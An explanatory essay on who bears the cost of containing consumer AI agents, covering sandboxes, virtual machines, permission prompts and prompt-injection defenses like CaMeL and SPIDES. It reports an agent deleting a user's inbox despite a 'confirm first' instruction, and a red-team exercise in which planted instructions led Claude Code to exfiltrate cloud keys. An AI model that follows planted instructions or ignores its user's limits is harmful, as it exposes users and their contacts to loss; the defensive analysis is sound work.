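# Who pays for containing consumer AI agents, and how cost shapes people's safety choices

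## What does containing a consumer agent mean, and who could pay for it?

A *consumer agent* is an AI system that takes actions for a private person. It can read and send messages, open files, run programs, browse the web and spend money. Unlike a chatbot that only explains an electricity bill, an agent with the right access can pay it. *Containment* means using controls outside the agent's AI model to limit what the agent can reach, so that the limits hold even when the model errs or somebody manipulates it. Examples include a locked-down virtual computer and blocked network access. These limits cost money, take time and make the agent less useful, and the people who bear these burdens may not be the people the limits protect.

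*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes the demand for agents as derived demand. People have an agent compile a price list for gas grills, for example, because they want a better result or less effort, not because they enjoy the process. A safeguard that hands the effort back to them therefore removes part of the agent's benefit.

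The consumer agents of late 2026 differ mainly in whose computer does the work. Cloud assistants run on the vendor's machines. Meta's Muse launched in September 2026, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reported that each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. OpenAI's rival product, dots, came out at the end of that month for paying ChatGPT customers and reached the Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples, such as spotting an unexpected rise in an internet bill and, after the user approves, starting a refund request for a television that now sells for $300 less. Smaller firms offer similar services. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach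 in San Francisco, whose agent recovered $250 on returns that she would once have let go. It also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she said saved her about 40 minutes.

Desktop agents work on the user's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Cowork does office tasks inside a folder the user selects. ChatGPT Work runs scheduled tasks through connected apps and has a built-in browser on the desktop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

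Self-hosted agents leave nearly everything to the user. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source program from November 2025. The research firm Forrester explains in *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* that it runs on the user's hardware or on a cloud machine, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, forwards them to a model such as Claude, and acts on them with access to files, commands and a browser. Many enthusiasts bought a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop computer, just to keep it running. A major update in September changed installation and security, among other things, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

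People are adopting these products faster than they are coming to trust them. Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store in September (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*). That month, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

### One mailbox and one electricity bill

Suppose a user connects an agent to a mailbox and a payment card, and tells it to sort the mail every morning and pay the electricity bill when it comes. To do this, the agent has to open each new message, decide what to file or delete, find the bill, read the amount and the payee, and send the money.

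A lot can go wrong without an attacker. The agent might file a tax letter under advertising, or treat a reminder as a second bill and pay twice. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports a worse case from February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

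The other source of loss is *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants text in a page, message or file, and an agent reads the text and mistakenly follows it as an instruction. A mail agent is especially exposed because anyone who knows the address can send it text. The agent might then pay the wrong party or send private mail to a stranger. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted by Krebs on Security, says an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that sorts mail and pays bills has the first two, and it also has the third if it can send messages.

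The user's contacts also have something to lose, though they never chose to install the agent. The user's mailbox contains messages they wrote, and any message sent from the user's account carries the user's name. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, and warned that an intruder could use one to read months of private conversations and impersonate the owner to the owner's contacts.

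### Limiting reach and checking actions

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with every new ability and every new account the agent can use. *Blast radius* means the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

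Two hypothetical set-ups for an agent that pays the electricity bill show how much the worst case can vary. In the first, the agent can read, send and delete all mail, and it holds a card with a $5,000 limit. The user could lose all their mail and $5,000, a stranger could get copies of the mail, and every contact could receive false messages. A thief could also use emailed password resets to get into the user's other accounts. In the second, the agent can read and label mail but cannot send or delete it, and its card can spend at most $200 a month, only at the electric company, which would probably credit an overpayment. Both set-ups could use the same model, and it could be equally easy to fool in each.

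*Supervision* is a different approach, in which a person or a program checks the agent's actions one by one without changing what the agent can reach. Its most familiar form is the *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Meta's agent Muse requires a separate approval for each purchase, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Software can also do the checking. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a company blog post from August, discusses Anthropic's decision to make automatic checking the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, in place of a prompt for each step.

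Yue tried to supervise her agent by telling it to "confirm before acting," but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction. Anthropic says that instructions and training shape what an agent tends to do, while a boundary in its environment determines what it can do. Claude Cowork, for instance, can open a folder in a mode that lets it read and write files but not delete them. If Yue's mailbox had had the same restriction, her agent could not have deleted her emails, whether or not it followed her instruction.

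Most products combine containment and supervision. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes containing each dot in its own computer and supervising it with a separate check before it acts. The mix matters for cost because one approach can partly replace the other. Anthropic observes that an agent inside a tight enough boundary can run without approval of each action. Supervision can stand in for containment only if the supervisor understands the request. Anthropic could launch Claude Code with permission prompts because most of its users were programmers who could read the commands. For Cowork, whose users are less technical, the company chose a virtual machine that is always on.

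Whoever ships the product usually chooses these limits. A *default setting* is the configuration a user has unless they change it. For a self-hosted agent, the default may be no isolation. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on personal devices without a virtual machine, a separate network or firewall rules around it.

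### Five kinds of cost

Containment has five kinds of cost: computing and hardware, engineering and support, the user's time, tasks the agent can no longer do, and losses that containment doesn't prevent.

Computing and hardware costs are the easiest to see. A virtual machine for each user takes memory, storage and processor time, so the bill grows with the number of users. It also depends on the containment method. Of the designs Anthropic compares, a light sandbox (a restricted space for a program on an existing computer) adds little delay, while a full virtual machine has to boot an operating system. For a home user of OpenClaw, this cost can be a second computer.

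Engineering and support cost more than they may seem to, because isolation breaks things. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure left the user with a product that didn't work. Anthropic moved the part that converses with the user outside and kept code execution inside, so the agent could at least help diagnose the fault. The isolation also prevented business customers' security software from seeing what the agent was doing, and Anthropic had to explain why.

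Users spend time setting limits, answering prompts and cleaning up afterwards. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI advises people to enable only the apps the current task needs, clear browser data after sensitive sessions and review app permissions regularly. It also warns against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." The advice is sensible, but a busy person would most like to make a request much like that one.

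Containment also limits what an agent can do. When Claude runs code in the ordinary claude.ai chat service, it works in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files and no workspace that lasts beyond the session. Anthropic says this limits both the damage the agent could do and its usefulness. The restricted mail agent described above cannot answer the electric company's letter, and it cannot pay the water bill until someone adds the water company to the card. At the extreme, some people forgo the agent altogether. In Forrester's piece, the writer nearly installed OpenClaw at home but decided that no personal use justified that level of access.

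The last item to count is the losses that containment doesn't prevent, since no boundary protects what lies inside it. A compromised Claude could still damage the files in the folder that the user had opened to it. Files can also leak through permitted connections. Anthropic describes a case in which Cowork's sandbox worked as designed and files still left through an address on the approved list. These losses belong in the count because a cheaper boundary usually means larger ones. If a household saves $600 by not buying a second computer and the agent later wipes the first, that loss has to be subtracted from the savings.

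### Who could pay

Six parties could end up bearing some of these costs. The table shows what each might pay at first and where it might pass the cost on.

| Party | What it might pay first | Where the cost can go next |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Hardware, time, forgone tasks, losses that nobody refunds | Usually nowhere |
| The agent vendor | Isolated machines, engineering, support, some refunds | Subscriptions, transaction fees, lower profits |
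| The model provider | Training against manipulation, filters around the model | The price of using the model |
| The bank or website on which the agent acts | Fraud checks, disputes, refunds | Account fees, prices of goods |
| Insurers | Claims | Premiums |
| Outsiders | Leaked messages, fraud in the user's name, the clean-up | Nowhere, unless they have a legal claim |

The vendor and the model provider are sometimes the same company. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish firms that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from firms that adapt other companies' models. They note that training a model is mostly a fixed cost, while running agents is mostly a variable one. Giving every user a separate virtual machine adds to the variable cost. With OpenClaw, there may be no vendor between the user and the model provider, so the user has to isolate the agent instead of the vendor doing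 it.

The outsiders' row shows an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If an agent leaks a mailbox, the friends whose letters were in it bear such a cost.

The party that pays first for containment may not bear the final cost. Muse is free to use, so Meta pays first for each user's virtual machine. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by Platformer, says that Meta plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions, and *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, says that the plan also includes subscriptions. If shops pay that cut and then raise their prices, part of the cost of containing Muse reaches their customers, including those who have never used an agent. If competition keeps the shops from raising prices, their owners bear that part. OpenAI charges for dots, so it can pass the cost on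 to users more directly, through the subscription price. Someone who buys a Mac mini for OpenClaw both pays first and bears the final cost.

Losses can be passed on in the same way. Suppose the mail agent sends $400 to the wrong account. If the bank refunds it, the bank pays first and may recover the money in small amounts from all its customers. If the bank refuses, the household loses $400. The outcome depends on the *liability rule*, a rule of law or contract that determines who must bear a loss. For bank accounts, the rule is partly set by terms that banks are now rewriting with agents in mind.

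Such rules also affect how careful people are. *Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A user who is sure of a refund may stop reading permission prompts, and a vendor whose customers bear the loss from every mistake may spend too little on isolation. The *least-cost avoider* is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and it can differ from harm to harm. For the double-paid electricity bill, it may well be the electric company, whose records already show that nothing is due. For the leaked mailbox, it could be the user, the vendor or the mail service.

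## How much do isolation and filtering cost to run, and who gets the bill?

The price of isolation depends mostly on how much of a computer the agent gets to itself. It ranges from almost nothing, when the user's existing operating system enforces a few extra rules, to about $900 for a second computer.

### What each form of isolation uses

Every operating system has a *kernel*, the core program that controls memory, files and hardware for all the others. A *process sandbox* runs the agent on the user's own kernel but has the kernel refuse certain requests. Anthropic sandboxes Claude Code with Seatbelt, which comes with Macs, and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code can then read files but can write only inside the project folder, and it has no network access by default. The same rules apply to any program the agent starts, which matters because agents increasingly write and run throwaway scripts,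 according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. A sandbox needs little extra memory and starts quickly because it doesn't load a second operating system. Upkeep mainly means maintaining the list of permitted folders and addresses. The weakness of a sandbox is that a flaw in the shared kernel could let malicious code take over the whole computer.

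A *container* packages a program with its own files and settings, so that it runs as if on its own small system. An ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, still shares the host's kernel and so has the same weakness. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that runs in the claude.ai chat service, which puts a second kernel between the program and the host's. NVIDIA prefers this to full sharing but warns that it may protect less well than a virtual machine. Creating a container causes a short wait before code can run, and the container uses memory for as long as it exists. Anthropic deletes its containers after each session, which is easy to do and keeps old files from piling up.

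A *virtual machine* boots its own operating system, including a kernel, and usually takes a block of memory that other programs cannot use. Software for running one comes with macOS and some versions of Windows, so a home user mostly gives up memory rather than money. *OpenClaw* (2026), from the hosting company DigitalOcean, recommends 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory and two processors for one to five people using the OpenClaw agent, and more if the agent automates a browser. A virtual machine of that size would take a quarter of the 16 GB in a basic new Mac mini.

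NVIDIA says the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with that of calls to the AI model. This is more convincing for long tasks than for short ones. If an agent works for ten minutes, the user may never notice the virtual machine's startup time, but someone who asks for one quick calculation will. Virtual machines also need more upkeep, because the second operating system needs its own updates, and downloaded files, passwords and old scripts accumulate inside it. NVIDIA suggests destroying and rebuilding the machine on a schedule, such as weekly. Rebuilding more often leaves less for an intruder to find but makes users wait more.

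A *rented server* is usually a virtual machine in a hosting company's data center. It holds none of the user's own files unless the user puts them there. The host maintains the hardware, while the user enters the account keys, installs updates and restarts the agent after changing its settings. *DigitalOcean*, an installation page from the OpenClaw project, allows about 20 minutes for set-up. It also advises users to avoid ready-made server images from third parties unless they have reviewed the start-up scripts and firewall settings. That advice seems to cover DigitalOcean's own one-click OpenClaw server, which comes with firewall rules and a Docker sandbox. Trusting the image saves work, but users who are able to review it properly are probably the ones who need it least.

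The last form is a separate physical machine, which shares nothing with the user's main computer except the home network and any accounts the user connects. It protects the files on the main computer, but not a mailbox that the user has connected to the agent. Apple (2026) now markets the Mac mini for "always-on agentic computing". The upkeep is considerable even for an enthusiast. *I BUILT THE ULTIMATE OPENCLAW SETUP GUIDE* (Meria, 2026) provides nine scripts for securing such a machine. It recommends weekly backups, because most OpenClaw failures occur during or just after an update, and a $10 plug that imitates a monitor, because macOS works badly without a monitor attached.

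### Anthropic's comparison of three products

In May 2026, Anthropic compared how it isolates claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of isolation | Container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on the developer's machine | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Isolation overhead | Starting a container | Low delay | Booting a full virtual machine |
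| Reliance on the user | Not applicable | Must understand command-line code | Not applicable |
| Blast radius | The container | The local project folder | The folder the user has shared |

These entries are descriptions, not measurements in seconds or gigabytes, so on overhead they show at most which design is heavier. They also show that a lighter design can leave more work to users. Claude Code has the lightest isolation of the three, but its users have to judge technical requests, and by Anthropic's own count they approved about 93% of them. Cowork's users don't need that skill, but their computers have to boot a virtual machine. "Not applicable" is a little generous to Cowork, because its users still choose which folder to share and which outside services to connect, and those choices determine how much damage the agent can do.

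Booting the virtual machine affected reliability as well as speed, and Anthropic moved Cowork's *agent loop* out of it because of start-up failures. The agent loop takes the user's request, calls the model, carries out the next step and repeats. The original arrangement was stricter because no program outside the virtual machine was allowed to grant the agent an exception.

Anthropic says the change had minimal impact on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That seems plausible for code, but the agent's loop itself is no longer isolated.

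The company also moved local connectors, small programs that link the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated, and some had to communicate with a database on the user's computer anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install. So the company saved on engineering and support partly by leaving users and, in companies, administrators to decide whether to install them.

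### The cost of screening what the agent reads

An isolated agent still reads whatever people send it, so vendors can add a filter, a second model that checks each web page, email or file for planted instructions before the main model sees it. In Claude Code and Cowork, calls to outside tools pass through a relay program that can run this check. Anthropic says the second model can be small and fast because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning.

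The filter adds a delay every time the agent reads something. Anthropic accepts the delay because a later check might find nothing. Once a planted instruction has worked, the log contains only an authorized action that succeeded.

The filter also adds to the bill for model use, which Meria put at $30 to $90 a month for an agent that runs all day. If the small model costs a tenth as much per word as the main one and reads everything once, the filter would add at most about a tenth to that bill, or $36 to $108 a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the main model usually rereads the same page at each later step of a task, while the filter reads it only once. Meria also recommends a stronger design, in which a separate agent without tools summarizes untrusted text and the main agent sees only the summary. Such designs use more model time and can cause the agent to fail some tasks.

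### What isolation costs per user per year

The estimates below are for one person in the United States whose agent is busy for one hour a day. They assume 4 GB of memory and two processors, except for the separate computer, which has 16 GB, and the cheapest rented server. They leave out sales tax, the user's time and the bill for the model.

| Where the agent runs | Main assumptions | Cost per year | Who pays first |
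|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small computer | $899 spread over three years, plus electricity | $310 | User |
| Rented server | Cheapest ready-made OpenClaw server, or a 4 GB server at hourly rates | $144 to $455 | User |
| Virtual machine on the user's computer | 4 GB of extra memory spread over three years, plus electricity | $36 | User |
| Vendor-run container | Exists for one hour a day, or never switched off | $19 to $455 | Vendor |

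For the separate computer, the basic Mac mini with Apple's M6 chip costs $899, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces New Mac Mini With M6 and M5 Pro Chips* (2026), or about $300 a year if it lasts three years and has no resale value. The earlier M4 model draws 4 watts when idle and 65 at most, according to Apple's *Mac mini power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information*. If the M6 model draws the same, 23 idle hours and one hour at full power use 157 watt-hours a day, or 57 kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity would cost about $10 a year at the average of 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour that US households paid in August, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

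The purchase price adds far more to the yearly total than electricity does. In early November, *Apple's 5-star Mac mini gets an M6 upgrade* (Williams, 2026) reported a sale price of $779, which lowers the total to $270 a year. Keeping the $899 machine for five years instead of three would lower it to about $190.

The low figure for the rented server is DigitalOcean's starting price of $12 a month for a ready-made OpenClaw server, though a server at that price may be smaller than the company recommends. The high figure uses the hourly rates in DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing* (2026), which are $0.0158 per shared processor, $0.0040 per gigabyte of memory and $0.000137 per gigabyte of disk. At those rates, a server with two processors, 4 GB of memory and a 30 GB disk costs about $0.052 an hour, or $455 for a year of continuous use.

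Price also depends heavily on location. In its *Price adjustment* list, the German host Hetzner charges $6.49 a month ($78 a year) for its cheapest cloud server in Germany or Finland, and $20.49 a month ($246 a year) for its cheapest in the United States. Both prices exclude tax and the charge for a standard internet address.

A virtual machine on the user's own computer has no listed price, so its cost has to be estimated from the price of memory. The University of Michigan Tech Shop, a campus computer store, sells two versions of the M6 Mac mini that differ only in memory, at $1,269 (*Mac mini, 2026, Apple M6, 1TB SSD, 16GB RAM*) and $1,649 (*Mac mini, 2026, Apple M6, 1TB SSD, 32GB RAM*). The extra 16 GB costs $380, or about $24 per gigabyte. Four gigabytes for the virtual machine would cost $95, or $32 a year over three years. Running the computer at full power instead of idle for an hour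 a day adds $4 a year in electricity. Few people will pay the combined average, because someone with memory to spare pays only the $4, while someone who has to buy the whole 16 GB upgrade pays about $131 a year.

DigitalOcean's hourly rates provide an estimate of what the vendor-run container costs the vendor. DigitalOcean charges by the second, so a machine that is kept for one hour a day and then deleted costs $19 a year. Storing 30 GB of the user's files between sessions adds about $35 a year. A large vendor that runs its own data centers, or packs many containers onto each machine, probably pays less than these retail rates.

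So the cost of isolation depends less on its form than on how long the machine runs and whether somebody has to buy it new. Forrester advises employers who allow self-hosted agents to require either dedicated devices or virtual machines, but on these assumptions a separate computer costs almost nine times as much as a local virtual machine. Some of that difference pays for a computer that keeps working while the laptop is closed, rather than for safety. A person who wants a morning briefing at seven needs an always-on machine whether or not the agent is contained.

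Isolation is also often not the largest expense. Meria's model bill is $360 to $1,080 a year, and even the low end is more than the separate computer costs. That is one enthusiast's estimate from March, for an agent that could also watch an online shop and research stocks, so a household whose agent only sorts mail and pays bills would probably spend less. The user's time could matter just as much, since one hour of upkeep a month, valued at $20, would add $240 a year to the cost of any machine the user maintains.

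These prices have risen quickly. The basic Mac mini cost $599 when the previous model came out and $799 after Apple raised its prices in June, and it now costs $899. Hetzner's entry-level server in Germany and Finland rose from €2.99 to €3.99 a month in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hetzner to raise prices by up to 37 percent from April 1*, and to €5.49 in June. Its cheapest American server almost tripled in price in June, from $6.99 a month. The April increase came from more expensive memory and storage, according to heise online's *Hetzner increases prices from April 1*. Every set-up in the table uses memory, so a shortage raises the cost of all four.

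### Who gets the first bill, and what gets cheaper with scale

Who pays first depends on where the agent runs. With a cloud agent such as Muse, the vendor does. At the rates above, a million users would cost it $19 million a year if each user's machine ran for an hour a day, and $455 million if the machines ran all the time. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to shut down idle machines, while the owner of a Mac mini has almost no reason to, since leaving it idle all year uses about $6 of electricity.

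Users of a self-hosted agent buy the computer or rent the server, and they usually pay for the model too. OpenClaw also lists Oracle's free server tier as an option, though signing up can be difficult. Oracle covers the cost of that server, presumably to attract paying customers.

The developer and the user split the cost of containing a desktop agent. Anthropic pays to build and maintain Cowork's virtual machine, and the user supplies the memory and electricity to run it. The user gets no invoice for that share and may notice only that the computer is slower, or that the next one needs more memory.

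Rising prices reach these groups at different times. A person who buys a Mac mini today pays the higher price at once. Hetzner's April increase applied to both existing and new customers, but its June increase exempted servers that people were already renting. A vendor with a fixed subscription price absorbs the increase until it raises that price or cuts back on the machines.

Engineering costs per user fall most clearly with scale. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, Anthropic spent much of its effort on network settings, on how its internal services identify one another, and on managing the containers. Such work costs about the same for a thousand users as for ten million, so a hypothetical $10 million bill would come to $10,000 per user at the smaller scale and $1 at the larger. Self-hosters get some of the same benefit when they share their work, as Meria did by publishing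 the scripts for free, but each still has to run them and check the result.

Idle time also costs less per customer at scale. According to Meria, an agent's computer spends 99% of its time waiting for the model to respond. A vendor can use that time for other customers, which the owner of a single Mac mini cannot do. The saving is limited because many people want their mail sorted at about the same time in the morning, and the vendor needs enough machines to meet that demand.

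Several people can also save by sharing one server, but that weakens the isolation between them. DigitalOcean recommends 8 GB and four processors for an OpenClaw server with 5 to 20 users. At its hourly rates, and with the same 30 GB disk, that server costs about $874 a year, or $44 each for 20 people, compared with $455 for one person using a server alone. Unless something else separates the 20 users, one manipulated agent might reach the data of all of them. Anthropic also has to keep claude.ai's customers apart, and it says that protecting them from one another is one of the main purposes of that product's isolation.

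Other costs rise in proportion to use. Each running virtual machine needs its own memory, and DigitalOcean charges the same hourly rate per gigabyte for large and small servers. A filter has to read each new email separately, so screening twice as many emails costs about twice as much. A big vendor may negotiate lower prices for memory and model use, but it still pays for every additional user.

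## What does containment cost the user in time and lost usefulness?

The yearly costs in the previous section leave out the user's time. When an agent often asks permission, that time can be worth more than the isolation costs. The best figures come from the permission prompts in Anthropic's Claude Code.

### What the approval figures show

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code originally handled permissions. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running any but a few harmless commands. Constantly clicking "approve" slowed programmers down and led to *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic says this fatigue appeared within weeks.

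Users approved about 93% of prompts. That figure alone isn't enough to tell whether they judged well or were rubber-stamping, because most requests from a working agent are harmless and deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A careful user refuses all 10, plus 60 harmless ones that seem unnecessary. A careless user who refuses 70 at random has the same 93% approval rate but lets through about 9 of the 10 harmful requests. To tell these users apart, Anthropic would need to know what share of the harmful requests each one refused.

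The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

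That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users would catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Half of all work steps last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who has turned to something else can easily miss one. People who had a bad experience early on may never have reached 750 sessions.

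A firm boundary saves time because the user decides once, in advance, where the agent may work, instead of answering many questions along the way. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% in its internal testing. Prompts now appear mainly when an action would cross the boundary, such as contacting a new web address. If 100 prompts used to include one harmful request, and that request needs to cross the boundary, the user now has to find it among 16. However, nobody reviews most changes inside the boundary.

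A boundary also holds when an attacker has fooled the user. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code ready-made instructions that included copying the employee's cloud access keys to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A permission prompt would probably have done little good, since the employee already believed the task was legitimate, but blocking the network connection would have stopped the theft.

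Automatic checking also saves time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. Missing the other one in six or so is tolerable only if the containment boundary limits what those actions can do.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

People who click through prompts may be making a sensible choice. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that users who ignore security advice are often rational, because following it burdens them more than the attacks do. He was writing about passwords, website addresses and browser warnings. All users spend effort on such advice every day, while only the few who would otherwise become victims benefit.

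By Herley's test, security advice is worth following only if its yearly cost per user is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is how much the advice reduces the fraction of users an attack harms each year and *H* is the cost to each victim. Herley thinks security experts tend to ask only whether the benefit is above zero, which treats the user's time as free.

Phishing uses fake websites or messages to trick people into giving up their passwords. Herley started from estimated US phishing losses of $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a person earns 33 cents in a little under three minutes (Herley's figure is 2.6). If anti-phishing advice takes longer than that each year, the user's time is worth more than the losses the advice could prevent, even if it works perfectly. Banks refunded most of the stolen money, so many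 users had even less to gain.

Herley then did the calculation in time alone. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and he assumed that each victim spent 10 hours sorting it out, which averages 2.22 minutes a year across all users. Checking website addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. If users' time is valued at twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost the country $15.9 billion a year to avoid $96 million of clean-up.

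The argument is limited because the $60 million is what criminals stole from a population in which some people were already careful. If everyone stopped checking, phishing would pay better, and losses might rise. Herley's paper recommends retiring outdated advice, ranking the rest, and aiming it at the people most at risk, rather than dismissing all advice as useless.

One of Herley's examples closely resembles permission prompts. Browsers warn users when a website's security certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity, has expired or doesn't match the site. As far as Herley could determine, every such warning that users saw was a false alarm, because phishing sites mostly didn't use certificates. Over time, users learned to click through the warnings.

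### The same calculation for an agent

The yearly cost of an agent's prompts is the number of prompts multiplied by the time each takes and the value of that time. The benefit is the yearly chance of a harmful action, multiplied by the share of such actions the user would catch and the loss each would cause.

The table assumes that the user's time is worth $20 an hour, that the user catches half of the agent's harmful actions, and that each one missed costs $5,000. That is the card limit in the looser of the two mail-agent set-ups described earlier. As before, the household's agent works for one hour a day and asks a question every three minutes. The second row applies the same rate of questions to 20 hours a week, the average time Anthropic says Claude Code users spend in the tool.

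| What the agent asks about | Prompts per day | Seconds each | Cost of time per year | Yearly chance of a $5,000 loss at which prompts pay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change, household agent | 20 | 6 | $243 | 9.7% |
| Every change, 20 hours a week | 57 | 6 | $693 | 28% |
| Only boundary crossings (84% fewer), household agent | 3.2 | 6 | $39 | 1.6% |
| Only payments and outgoing messages | 1 | 15 | $30 | 1.2% |

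On these assumptions, a household that approves every change spends $243 worth of time a year, several times the $36 that a local virtual machine costs. Approving every change is worth that time only if the agent would otherwise lose the household $5,000 at least about once every ten years. If the agent asks only at the boundary, the break-even rate falls to about one such loss every 64 years.

These figures assume that a user spends six seconds on each request, which is enough to glance at it. Reading it properly might take 20 seconds, which would raise the cost in the first row to $811. They also assume that the share caught stays at half, which is unlikely as prompts multiply, because of approval fatigue. So the set-up with the most prompts probably costs the most and protects least per prompt.

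A tight spending limit also reduces how much approvals can save. If the agent's card is limited to $200 a month, catching half of the bad payments saves at most $100 for each month in which one would have happened. Approving every change would then be worthwhile only if bad payments would otherwise occur in more than two months a year. Containment can therefore make most approval prompts not worth answering.

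The comparison with phishing is imperfect because an agent can do more damage. Herley's figures imply that the average phishing victim lost about $90, while an agent with a $5,000 card could lose more than 50 times that in one mistake, and delete a mailbox as well. The formula allows for larger losses, but it uses averages. A household that cannot afford to lose $5,000 may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that risk, as people do when they buy insurance.

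Herley also had an estimate of how many people fell for phishing each year. The approval figures for Claude Code don't include a similar rate, so a user cannot tell whether the real risk is above or below 9.7%. Refunds may not help, because no bank can restore deleted mail. A user who compares only their own time with their own losses also leaves out the contacts whose messages could leak, so ignoring prompts may be rational for the user but leave people worse off overall.

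### Tasks that a protected agent fails

CaMeL, a design that defends against planted instructions, divides the work between two models. One writes the whole plan as a short program before it receives any outside data. The other reads that data but has no tools. Text planted in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

The drawback is that a CaMeL agent has to plan for everything in advance. Suppose it opens an electricity bill and finds that the company wants a meter reading first. An ordinary agent would look for the reading, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that most of the failures it examined had this cause.

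That paper tested five models on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, with a lead agent delegating work to four specialists. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Stronger models seem better at foreseeing what a plan will need, so the drop may keep shrinking as models improve. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model cannot look at an output and adapt.

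Household tasks look more like those in AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel, with planted instructions to test security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and an extended version that also controls what the agents tell each other cut the rate to zero. Again, the strongest models lost fewer tasks than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

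The gain in security varied even more than the loss of usefulness. Attacks on unprotected GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time, while none succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5. On this test, a GPT-5.5 user would give up some completed tasks for no measurable gain in security. But according to the paper, the result may reflect the particular attacks in the test, since attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in a large competition. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.7 on another test, where about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, but 5 to 6% did when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A mail agent is exposed to this kind of repeated attack, because a stranger can easily send it 100 emails.

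A newer design lets the agent complete more tasks. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted and private parts of a web page from a browser agent behind placeholders. The agent can pass a placeholder along without seeing the content behind it, have a separate model without tools process that content, or ask to see it. Once the agent has seen untrusted text, the user must approve any consequential action, such as placing an order.

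The researchers built 28 linked websites, including a shop and a social network, and gave the agent 56 ordinary tasks. The table combines their results for two groups of tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with SPIDES | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | −5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | −7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 0 |
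| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | +9 |

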